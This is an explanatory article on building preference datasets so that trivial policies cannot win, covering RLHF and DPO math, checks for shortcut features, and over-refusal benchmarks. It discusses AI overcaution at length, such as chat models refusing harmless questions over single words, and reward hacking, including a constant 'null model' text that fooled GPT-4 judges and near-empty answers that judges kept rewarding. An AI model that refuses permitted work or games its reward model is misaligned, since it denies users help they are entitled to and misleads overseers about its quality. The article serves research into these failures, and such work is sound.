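# Designing preference datasets so that trivial policies cannot win

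## How preference data train a model, and what a trivial policy is

Developers of chat assistants train their language models partly on preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen because somebody judged it better and the other marked rejected. Suppose a team wants its assistant to turn down dangerous requests. It collects ten thousand such requests and writes two answers to each, one that refuses and one that complies. The refusal is always better, so the team always marks it as chosen. After training, the model refuses all ten thousand requests, but it also refuses to explain how vaccines work or to help a customer who has forgotten a banking password.

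All the labels were correct, but they fit two very different rules equally well. The team intended "refuse if the request is dangerous", but "always refuse" fit too. A model viewed as a rule that turns prompts into answers is called a policy. A policy is trivial if it ignores the prompt or uses only a surface cue in it. A good preference dataset must, among other things, ensure that no trivial policy does as well as the intended one. Tracing a label from the person who gives it to the change it makes in the model helps show how a trivial policy can do so well.

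### Preference pairs and who labels them

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of writing good answers for the model to copy: people and models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. However, "chosen" is only a relative label. It means that the answer was preferred to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. For example, a refusal may be chosen over reckless instructions without ever being compared with a careful partial answer.

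So what a model can learn from a pair depends on how its two answers differ. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with a phishing website. One answer declines and warns of the legal consequences, while the other declines and offers guidance on gathering data legitimately. A model can learn something about how to refuse from this pair, but it can't learn how to be both helpful and safe from two bare refusals, whichever one the labeler picks.

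The labels come from people, other language models, or programs when they can check the answer. According to Lambert, one human comparison cost about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from a strong model cost less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Bias is the greater concern for trivial policies because random mistakes largely cancel over thousands of pairs, but a labeling model with a slight bias toward long answers will favor them in every batch. People can have such biases too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators make their judgments under instructions and time pressure, and that they may reward a false answer for its confidence.

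### From labels to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then train a second model, the reward model, on the preference pairs. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that scores an answer to a given prompt with a single number. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

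The link between labels and scores is normally the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two answers to the same prompt, r is the score, and P is the predicted probability that a labeler picks a. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a 2-point lead for a gives about 88%, and a 5-point lead gives more than 99%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs.

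Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 100 points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The loss keeps falling as the chosen answer's lead grows, but never reaches zero. This does no harm when labelers sometimes disagree, because too large a lead makes the loss on the occasional contrary label very high. If the labels never disagree, no finite lead minimizes the loss.

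The Bradley-Terry model simplifies real preferences, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, lists two ways in which they depart from it. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also differ from one another in ways that pairwise labels cannot reveal. But neither problem is needed to explain the assistant that refuses everything. People prefer a refusal over bomb-making instructions about as consistently as they prefer anything, and the formula fits those labels very well.

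*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the score as a summary of whatever the labelers were responding to in the answers they saw. The data don't determine what the score should be for other answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about features. Many reward functions explain the same comparisons, so a feature that merely accompanies good answers can be indistinguishable from one that makes them good. For example, "ten points for refusing" and "ten points for refusing a dangerous request" assign identical scores on the ten thousand pairs.

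### From scores to a policy

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a deduction from the score that grows as the model moves away from the starting model. It is based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and its strength is set by β. The penalty is large when the new model often gives answers that the starting model hardly ever gave. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. That answer could plausibly be a stock refusal.

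The policy that strikes the best balance between score and penalty has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

The left side, π(y|x), is the probability that the trained policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The score r(x,y) enters through an exponential, so each extra point multiplies the probability by the same factor. This factor grows as β shrinks, so a large β keeps the policy close to the starting model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the right side must still be rescaled so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to one.

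In an invented example, the starting model refuses a harmless request 10% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores a refusal 2 points above any answer. With this same mistake, the best policy refuses 23% of the time at β = 2, 45% at β = 1, 86% at β = 0.5, and practically always at β = 0.1. However, β should not be interpreted by itself because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying all the scores by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it.

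The result of training also depends on the starting model. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) explains that training under a KL penalty reweights answers the starting model already supports and cannot add ones it rules out. Language models rule out almost nothing entirely, but how likely an answer is at the start still matters in practice. A model that already has a stock refusal needs only modest reweighting to use it everywhere, but enormous reweighting to give a careful answer it almost never writes.

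Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the formula above and solve it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The rescaling total Z(x) is the same for both answers to prompt x, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other, leaving a difference that depends only on the policy and the starting model. An answer's implicit score, β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), measures how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did. DPO trains the policy to give chosen answers higher implicit scores than rejected ones. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF, but a team that switches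 to it is still fitting the same labels, so the policy can still learn a simple rule that fits them.

### Three ways for a trivial policy to win

Simple rules of this sort usually rely on a shortcut feature, a surface property that predicts the chosen answer without making it better. The plainest example is refusal, where the model declines every request. Verbosity means writing more than the question needs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains its appeal: producing a trait that correlates with high scores is easier than reasoning better. Hedging means qualifying or blurring an answer so that it commits to little. The extreme case is an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know", which Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes as harmless and completely useless.

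A trivial policy can win in three different situations, and a fix for one may not help with another. Refusal is the example for all three.

In the team's original dataset, refusal wins every pair. The intended policy and the policy that always refuses give the same kind of answer to every prompt, so no score computed on that data can distinguish them. Adding another forty thousand dangerous requests would not change this. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a related warning that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn only a coarse preference for refusals or a certain format. How the model treats harmless requests then depends on the starting model and how the network happens to generalize.

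The KL penalty is least dependable when it is needed to settle this tie in favor of the starting model's more helpful habits. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers two answers, one of which always wins. To predict that with certainty, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite gap between their scores. With an infinite gap, the formula for the best policy gives the losing answer probability zero, however strong the penalty is. Small samples make this worse, because an answer that people prefer 80% of the time will win three out of three independent comparisons slightly more than half the time, and the preference will then look certain in the data.

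The result has two limitations. First, reward models in practice stop well short of infinite scores, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this underfitting is part of why ordinary RLHF may be more robust than DPO, which has no separate reward model to underfit. Second, the result concerns only the prompts in the data, where refusing was right. The harm comes if the huge gap carries over to requests about vaccines and passwords. The theorem doesn't establish whether it will, so a team that includes no such requests in its data is relying on chance to prevent it.

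If the team now swaps a thousand of the dangerous requests for harmless ones, with the helpful answer chosen, always refusing no longer ties with the intended policy. It wins 90% of the pairs, a figure anyone can calculate before training, while the intended policy wins them all. With enough training, the model should learn the intended policy, but always refusing is easier to learn, which gives it a head start. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that some early assistants met every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution. It argues that "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on prompts that try to draw out harmful behavior. Giving that answer takes far less sophistication than being helpful.

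The head start can be explained by the loss function. Before training, the two answers in each pair have equal implicit scores, so every pair pushes the model with the same force, nine thousand toward refusal and one thousand away from it. Each pair's push shrinks as the model comes to rank it correctly and grows if the model ranks it wrongly. If the model cannot yet tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, it can only raise or lower refusals across the board, and the two sides balance when refusal leads by about 2.2 points, the natural logarithm of nine. After that, the model can reduce the loss much further only by learning to tell the requests apart. Whether it gets that far depends on how hard the distinction is and how long the team trains. A team that stops early will see 90% accuracy and may be satisfied with it.

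Suppose instead that the team splits its data evenly between five thousand dangerous requests and five thousand harmless ones. Always refusing now wins only half the pairs. But the dangerous requests are full of words like "kill", "hack" and "bomb", while the harmless ones are about recipes and holidays. A policy can use this cue to win every pair if it refuses prompts that contain a violent word and answers the rest. This policy is trivial even though it reads the prompt, because it ignores what makes a request dangerous.

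Lambert recalls that users saw this in several chat models released in 2023, which refused harmless questions because of single words. One of them, asked how to kill a Linux process, replied that it could not help to harm processes "or any other living being". Lambert cautions that such replies also reflected how companies deployed the models, including the standing instructions placed before each conversation, so a silly refusal alone does not show that the training data were at fault.

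Changing the proportions doesn't help against a cue like this, because the violent word still matches the label at any ratio. The team needs prompts where the two don't match, such as the question about the Linux process with the helpful answer chosen. One such prompt is enough in principle to distinguish the keyword policy from the intended one, but one pair in ten thousand hardly changes the model. The keyword policy still wins nearly every pair, so it has a head start of its own.

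## Testing a dataset for trivial winners before training

A team can find many of these problems before training, because checking whether a simple rule wins a pair requires only the data. The team first lists the trivial policies that might win and counts the share of pairs each one wins. It then trains a classifier to guess the chosen answer without seeing the prompt, and reads the pairs the classifier gets right.

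### Listing the candidates

The list starts with the obvious rules: always refuse, prefer the longer answer, hedge, refuse whenever an alarming word appears. Other candidates depend on who labeled the data, and a team may not think of them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for finding them without guessing in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's numerical representation into many features. Only a few features are active at once, so a person can usually name each one. The paper reports that a small number of these features accounted for most of what black-box models could predict about the labels in seven datasets. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at five to ten.

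The same feature can make a response more likely to win in one dataset and less likely in another. Reddit users preferred informality and jokes, while the annotators of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, disliked them. Users of LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. A team that includes such votes should add "never refuse" to its list. Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, which improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

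The list should also include which model wrote each answer. If one model wrote most of the chosen answers, a policy could win by sounding like that model. A reward model may also favor some models' answers from the start. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, compared how different reward models ranked answers from the same eight models. Each tended to rank its own base model's family slightly higher than the other reward models did.

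### Counting what each one wins

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, define the share of pairs that the trait alone gets right:

Acc = P(only the chosen answer has the trait) + ½·P(both answers have it, or neither does)

Ties count half because a rule based only on the trait would have to guess at random. A trait that scores 50% doesn't help predict the label. A trait that scores 20% is as useful to a model as one that scores 80%, since the model can learn to pick answers without it.

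Suppose a team has 1,000 pairs, each of which sets a refusal against an answer, and its labelers chose the refusal in 800. "Always refuse" wins 80% of the pairs. To see how hard that pulls on a model, imagine a reward that can detect only whether something is a refusal. It gives refusals w points and everything else zero, so under the Bradley-Terry model a refusal wins with probability σ(w). The total loss is

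−800·log σ(w) − 200·log σ(−w)

and it is lowest where σ(w) = 0.8, which gives w = ln(800/200) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Under a KL penalty, the best policy's odds of refusing are then the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(w/β), which here equals 4^(1/β). If the starting model refuses 10% of the time, its odds of refusing are 1 to 9. At β = 1 they become 4 to 9, a refusal rate of 31%. At β = 0.5 the factor is 16 and the rate is 64%. At β = 0.1 the factor is over a million, and the policy practically always refuses. The factor is the same for harmless and harmful prompts, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the prompt is harmful.

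If the team rebalances to 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, with the refusal chosen only for the harmful ones, the weight falls to ln 1 = 0 and the pull disappears. But the rule "refuse if an alarming word appears" may still win every pair. The table counts the wins of both rules. Every row except the last assumes that all harmful prompts contain an alarming word.

| Make-up of the 1,000 pairs | Wins for "always refuse" | Wins for "refuse if an alarming word appears" |
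|---|---|---|
| 800 harmful, 200 harmless, no alarming words in the harmless ones | 800 | 1,000 |
| 500 harmful, 500 harmless, no alarming words in the harmless ones | 500 | 1,000 |
| 500 harmful, 500 harmless, alarming words in 50 of the harmless ones | 500 | 950 |
| 500 harmful, 500 harmless, alarming words equally common in both halves | 500 | 500 |

Fifty counterexamples can still leave a model refusing most prompts that contain an alarming word. In the third row, 550 prompts contain such a word, and the refusal wins for 500 of them. A reward that depends on both the word and the refusal gives refusals a weight of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 on these prompts. At β = 0.5, a model that started by refusing 10% of them ends up refusing 92%. The rule drops to chance only when alarming words are as common among harmless prompts as among harmful ones, which is one reason to write matched prompts.

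These figures measure how strong the pull is, but they don't predict the result of training. The 64% applies if the model learns only the proportions, whereas a real reward model reads the whole prompt and can learn to tell the requests apart.

A trait can also fail to predict the chosen answer across the whole dataset but still predict it within each type of prompt. Suppose one model writes all the chosen answers and uses headings in 80% of its math answers and 20% of its coding answers, while another writes all the rejected answers and does the reverse. With equal numbers of math and coding prompts, half the chosen and half the rejected answers have headings, so "prefer headings" scores exactly 50%. But it scores 80% on the math pairs, and "avoid headings" scores 80% on the coding pairs. A model can easily tell math from code, so it can use both rules. Curci and colleagues prove that with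 two fixed generators, such gaps don't average out as more data is collected.

The team should count wins within each domain and within groups of prompts that share a cue. A lopsided count is a warning when the grouping should not affect the right answer, as with prompts containing the word "kill". It is not a fault when the grouping should affect the answer. In the balanced dataset, for example, refusing wins every harmful pair, as it should.

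### Training a response-only baseline

Counting catches only the rules that somebody thought of. A response-only baseline is a classifier that learns to guess the chosen answer from the answers alone, and it can combine many weak cues. Curci and colleagues used a simple version that other teams can copy, a logistic regression on 11 formatting features of each answer, such as bold text and hash marks. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, each time training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth. They kept all answers to a prompt in the same fold so that information about the prompt could not leak from the training data into the test.

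They were examining a cheap way of making preference data, in which a large model writes every chosen answer and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. Nobody has to judge the answers, because the larger model is usually better. On grade-school math problems, formatting alone separated the chosen from the rejected answers with an AUROC of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so chance is 50%.)

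The 83% came from two OLMo 2 models, and their data would have passed a length check. In the two OLMo 2 pairs that Curci and colleagues measured, the chosen answer was longer only 44% to 48% of the time, compared with about 82% for pairs of Qwen3 models and 87% for Gemma 2.

DPO on these single-generator pairs produced high training scores but little benefit beyond them. The policies ranked the training pairs correctly far more often than they did with a dataset in which many models wrote the answers and a language model judged them, a difference of about 27%. Yet a small OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points across four benchmarks from the judged data and lost 0.14 on average from the single-generator data. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of the four models that Curci and colleagues trained, though it stayed well below the result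 from the judged data. These findings are consistent with the policies having learned to recognize the generator, but they don't prove it, because nobody removed the style cues and trained again. Curci and colleagues considered that impractical on a large dataset where the cues change from domain to domain.

A formatting baseline is weak by design, so a team will also want a strong one. The reward model itself is the natural choice, trained once on complete pairs and once with every prompt blanked out. The difference in accuracy on held-out pairs shows how much the prompts contribute. If the blanked version reaches 78% and the full version 80%, the prompts do very little to help the model predict the labels.

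### Reading the pairs the baseline gets right

If the result is reliably above 50%, some rule that ignores the prompt beats chance on these pairs, and a reward model could reach the same accuracy in the same way. The rule isn't necessarily bad, because better answers often share real virtues, such as being clear or free of contradictions, that a model should learn to prefer whatever the prompt.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, ran into this problem with a benchmark where both answers are good and differ mainly in whether they suit a particular user. Without any information about the user, the best reward model scored almost 76%, although about 50% might be expected. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what one user asks for and what nearly everybody wants, such as clear structure or actionable advice.

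Ma and colleagues also trained two style-only classifiers, one on the frequencies of 150 function words ("the", "of", "but") and one on five measures such as sentence length and punctuation. These scored between 61% and 65%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the result is weaker evidence against stylistic shortcuts than they suggest. Their paraphrase test is more convincing. They had another model paraphrase every answer, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. Reward models that depended on particular phrasing would have done much worse, although the test may miss reliance on length and layout, which paraphrasing may leave roughly unchanged.

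Another innocent reason for a high score is that an answer often reveals its prompt, which matters a great deal for refusal data. In the balanced dataset, one pair contains a refusal and a cake recipe, and another contains a refusal and bomb-making instructions. A classifier that reads the full text of the answers can choose correctly in both pairs without the prompts, and in doing so it follows the intended policy. A full-text baseline score close to 100% is therefore weak evidence of a problem in such a dataset. Style-only baselines are easier to interpret because punctuation and sentence length reveal much less about the topic.

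This is why somebody has to read the pairs. The team sorts them by the classifier's confidence and reads those at the top, asking which trait distinguished the chosen answer and whether it would still deserve to win under a different prompt. Correct arithmetic would, but an opening apology wouldn't. If the readers can't decide, they can edit a copy of the answer so that only the suspect trait changes and ask labelers to compare again, as researchers do with length. The team also reads the pairs that the classifier confidently gets wrong, because a model could learn from these counterexamples that the shortcut fails. If there are only a handful, the team can collect more like them.

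A trivial rule can still win on a dataset where a baseline scores 50%. In the second row of the table, a baseline that detects only refusals scores 50%, while the alarming-word rule wins every pair. To catch this, the team can train one more classifier on the words in the prompt and a label marking which answer is the refusal. If this classifier wins nearly every pair, a policy can do the same by matching words, without understanding the request.

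Designers can build a dataset on which no response-only rule does well, even one based on real virtues. *RMGAP* (2026), another benchmark for reward models, starts from four answers in different styles and has a language model write a prompt to suit each one. On armed robbery, for example, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. A rule that ignores the prompt ranks the same answer first all four times, so it can be right only once.

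### Whether models and judges ignore prompts in practice

A shortcut in the data does harm only if models use it instead of reading the prompt. The best-known evidence that they may do this comes from language models used as judges. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the instruction, on three benchmarks judged by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the null model won 86.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, while the best verified real model at the time won 57.5%.

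That result is weaker evidence about trivial policies than it seems, because the winning text was built to confuse the judge, GPT-4, about which part of its input was the evaluation form and which part was the answer. GPT-4 chose that text because it misparsed the input, not because it preferred a stock answer. Constant texts that merely praised their own quality won less than 1% of comparisons.

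Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, accidentally found something closer to a trivial policy. During one training run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and only announced a solution, but the judge kept rewarding them. The researchers then gave a range of judges ten near-empty responses of this sort, along with the question and a correct reference answer. Averaged over five sets of questions, GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of these responses, Claude 4 12.4%, o1 6.0%, and Llama 3 70B, an older open model, 80.6%.

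To train a judge to reject empty responses, researchers cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to the first sentence, labeled them all as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The new judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses used to test it, although none of the test phrases appeared in the added data. An earlier judge trained on the 160,000 examples alone accepted only 1.1%, so most of the improvement over general-purpose models came from the ordinary training. The extra examples helped most in the worst case, where the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Both judges agreed with human graders about equally well.

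More recent judges look better on the simplest test. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) showed judges two identical answers, for which the only sensible verdict is a tie. Two Qwen models, each tested with neutral and strict instructions, never preferred either copy in 102 comparisons. But a judge that called everything a tie would also pass this test, so Usami and colleagues measured how often the judges picked the better of two different answers. The models did so 82% and 87% of the time with the neutral instructions, but only 59% and 79% with the strict ones. In a larger study with another Qwen model, the strict judge agreed with the label on 58 of 154 items about following precise instructions, where the details of the prompt matter most.

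The most direct test for a reward model is to remove the question from its input. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using models that score solutions to math problems. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. This raised average accuracy from 64.4% to 66.5%, or to 66.1% without the question. With a second reward model and a weaker language model, picking from eight solutions raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%, or to 32.2% without the question.

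Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is internally consistent. But when they paired the solutions with questions from other problems, the accuracy of the second reward model's picks fell to 24.0%, worse than using no reward model, so that model did use the question when there was one. A worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and goal, so removing the question leaves much of its information in place. The experiments covered only math, so they can't show whether a reward model would fail to distinguish a dangerous request from a harmless one.

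A team that repeats the test on its own reward model should compare rankings, not raw scores. The models that Xu and colleagues tested estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so each score is meaningful by itself. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) notes that in a model trained on preference pairs, only the difference between two answers' scores is meaningful. Removing the prompt may therefore shift both scores by ten points without changing that difference. The team should measure how often the chosen answer still scores higher than the rejected one when the prompt is removed or replaced with one from another pair.

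### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Swapping prompts can also repair a dataset. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, observe that both answers in an ordinary pair are on topic, so a reward model may never need the prompt to choose between them. If 80% of the chosen answers are longer, it can be right 80% of the time by picking the longer one. They train their robust reward model (RRM) on additional pairs in which the better answer depends on the prompt.

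The method first shuffles the dataset twice, which matches each prompt with two others at random. Each of those has its own chosen and rejected answer, so the original prompt now has six candidate answers, two of its own and four borrowed. These make 15 possible pairs. The original pair keeps its label. In the eight pairs that combine one of the prompt's own answers with a borrowed one, the method labels the prompt's own answer as the winner, even if it was the rejected answer and the borrowed one was chosen for its own prompt. The remaining six pairs contain two borrowed answers, and the method labels them as ties.

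Suppose 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones contain bold text. The shortcut "prefer bold" then wins 80% of the original pairs. In the eight mixed pairs, chosen and rejected answers each make up half of the winners and half of the losers, so bold text is equally common on both sides and the shortcut wins half the time. Over the nine pairs that have a winner, its win rate drops to (0.8 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or about 53%. The main attraction of the method is that this calculation works for any trait that doesn't depend on the prompt, including those nobody has noticed.

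Most of the new pairs are very easy, since an answer about tax law is plainly wrong for a question about pasta. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model over half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the 700,000 original pairs gave a total of 2.4 million pairs.

RRM reached 84.2% accuracy on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known better answers, against 80.6% for the ordinary reward model. Accuracy rose most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained by DPO on RRM's labels had a length-corrected win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 33.5% for one trained on the ordinary reward model's labels, and its answers were over a quarter shorter. Liu and colleagues also planted a stock opening phrase in 10% of the chosen answers. The ordinary reward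 model then favored answers that began with the phrase more than RRM did.

Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the added pairs remove the influence of such traits altogether, but a reward model could still get around those pairs. It could choose the on-topic answer when there is only one, score the answers equally when neither is on topic, and prefer bold text when both are. That rule fits every added pair and still gets 80% of the original pairs right. The planted-phrase test suggests that models don't fully adopt this rule, but the method only makes the shortcut less effective and doesn't rule it out.

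Refusals need special care because a stock refusal borrowed from one dangerous request is an equally good reply to another. The method still ranks it below the prompt's own rejected answer, which in a refusal dataset is the harmful one. Liu and colleagues assume that rejected answers are still acceptable, which is false for such data. Their safety accuracy rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, but dedicated safety data was only a small part of their mixture.

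In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a later method, which favors answers from which a decoder can reconstruct the prompt. It rated correct refusals as off topic and dangerous answers as relevant. They turn this signal off whenever it rates the chosen answer much less relevant than the rejected one. With RRM, a team could borrow refusals only for harmless prompts, where a helpful answer should beat them.

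## Measuring wrongful refusals with over-refusal benchmarks

A dataset can pass all of these checks and still produce a model that refuses too much, so the team also has to test the model. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. Tests made up only of dangerous requests can't measure it, because a model that always refuses gets a perfect score on them.

### Scoring harmful and harmless prompts together

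The harmless half of a test needs borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Ideally, each one forms a matched pair with a harmful prompt that has almost the same wording, such as "How do I kill a person?" A policy can reliably get both right only if it responds to what makes one of them dangerous. The table shows the results of five policies on an invented benchmark of 100 matched pairs, where both prompts in each pair contain the same alarming word.

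| Policy | Harmful prompts refused | Borderline prompts refused | Difference | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended policy | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always refuse | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always comply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse if an alarming word appears | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse at random, half the time | 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 |

A policy that ignores the prompt refuses harmful and harmless prompts equally often, so the difference between the two refusal rates is zero. The keyword rule also gets zero here, but only because the harmless prompts are borderline. If they were about recipes and holidays, it would again match the intended policy. A stricter measure counts a pair as right only if the policy refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one, but a policy that refuses a random share p of all prompts still gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right, at most a quarter.

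Some real models come close to these trivial policies. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tested their own small Portuguese-language model and four others on 218 harmful and 184 harmless prompts. TeenyTinyLlama had the lowest over-refusal rate, 5.4%, and would rank first on that number alone, but it refused only 3.2% of the harmful prompts. Tucano-2b4 refused 21.2% of the harmless prompts and 14.7% of the harmful ones, so both models' refusals depended little on whether a prompt was harmful. Menezes and colleagues' own model refused 97.2% of the harmful prompts and 9.2% of the harmless ones.

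### How designers find borderline prompts

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. Each type resembles unsafe requests in a different way. Some prompts use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, while others mention violence in a video game, ask for a definition, or request private information about a fictional character. Small edits turned these into 200 unsafe prompts, some of which serve as the contrast for two safe prompts. Because the two sets differ in size, a single accuracy figure would be misleading. A model that always complies would get 56% of the 450 prompts right, and one that always refuses would get 44%.

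XSTest's ten prompt types help show which kinds of safe prompts a model wrongly refuses. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts set in a safe context such as a game, but only 3 of the 25 about public information. GPT-4 refused very little except questions about fictional characters' private details, 52% of which it fully refused. Röttger and colleagues attribute such failures to lexical overfitting, their term for reacting to alarming words as the keyword rule does. They couldn't check this against the training data because neither Meta nor Mistral had published it.

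A model's over-refusal rate depends heavily on its system prompt. Removing Meta's system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals of safe prompts from 38% to 14%. Adding a safety instruction to a Mistral model raised its full refusals of unsafe prompts from 23.5% to 87.5%, and of safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%.

Writing prompts by hand limits a benchmark's size, and XSTest consists of short English questions with no earlier conversation. *OR-Bench* (2024) uses language models to generate prompts. It defines over-refusal as failing to help when a safe and plausible answer exists, for example when a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. It has 80,000 borderline prompts in ten categories, including a subset of about 1,000 hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts to detect models that answer everything. PHTest is a smaller generated set, and OKTest has 350 harmless questions that resemble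 harmful ones.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FalseReject* that a single round of generation produces prompts that are too simple and too alike. In their method, one model drafts a request that sounds dangerous but isn't, and a second judges whether it is unsafe. A pool of other models then tries to answer it. They keep the request only if at least one of these models refuses and a final check finds it harmless. Otherwise, the first model uses the feedback to revise it. The dataset has 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, including a test set of 1,100 that people reviewed. EvoRefuse has a similar aim but uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters prompts and keeps those most likely to draw refusals.

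Zhang and colleagues also ran a fixed group of models on five of these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Most useful for | Mean refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Finding which kind of resemblance triggers refusals | 12.1% |
| OKTest | 350 | Checking simple questions with alarming words | 19.8% |
| PHTest | 3,260 | Examining prompts whose harmlessness is disputable | 14.0% |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | Comparing many topics | 6.2% |
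| FalseReject | 16,000 | Testing ambiguous requests that newer models still refuse | 40.5% |

The same models refuse about 6% of the prompts in one set and 40% in another, so a refusal rate means little without the name of the prompt set. FalseReject's rate is high partly because FalseReject kept only prompts that at least one model in its pool refused.

CoCoNot is broader than the others because it includes requests that a model should decline for reasons other than danger, such as questions nobody can answer. It also includes similar requests that the model should fulfill. Other benchmarks cover settings that XSTest leaves out. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues) adds multi-turn conversations, and *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues) focuses on health questions.

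In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present OverBench, a benchmark that adapts to each model. They first record which of 30,000 prompts the target model refuses and train a small classifier to predict those refusals. They then estimate how much each word contributed to a predicted refusal and divide it by the word's frequency in English so that common words don't dominate. GPT-4o-mini writes a new harmless prompt around the three highest-scoring words. If the classifier predicts a refusal, the prompt joins the dataset and also becomes a starting point for further prompts. Each word can be used at most 50 times. The classifier only filters candidates, and Pu and colleagues calculate the final refusal rates from the target model's own answers.

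Doing this for 25 models produced 450,000 prompts. Google's Gemma models refused the most, and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models the least. Models from the same family often reacted to the same words, which suggests that this comes from shared training. OverBench has no set of harmful prompts that models should refuse, so a model that always complies gets a perfect score. Pu and colleagues recommend using it alongside tests of justified refusals. Some of its prompts are also derived from harmful ones, and if any are still harmful, a correct refusal counts as an error.

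### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The simplest way to score answers is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "as an AI". The alternative is to ask another language model to classify each answer. Röttger and colleagues compared both methods with their own labels, which two people assigned to each answer. The table counts full and partial refusals together.

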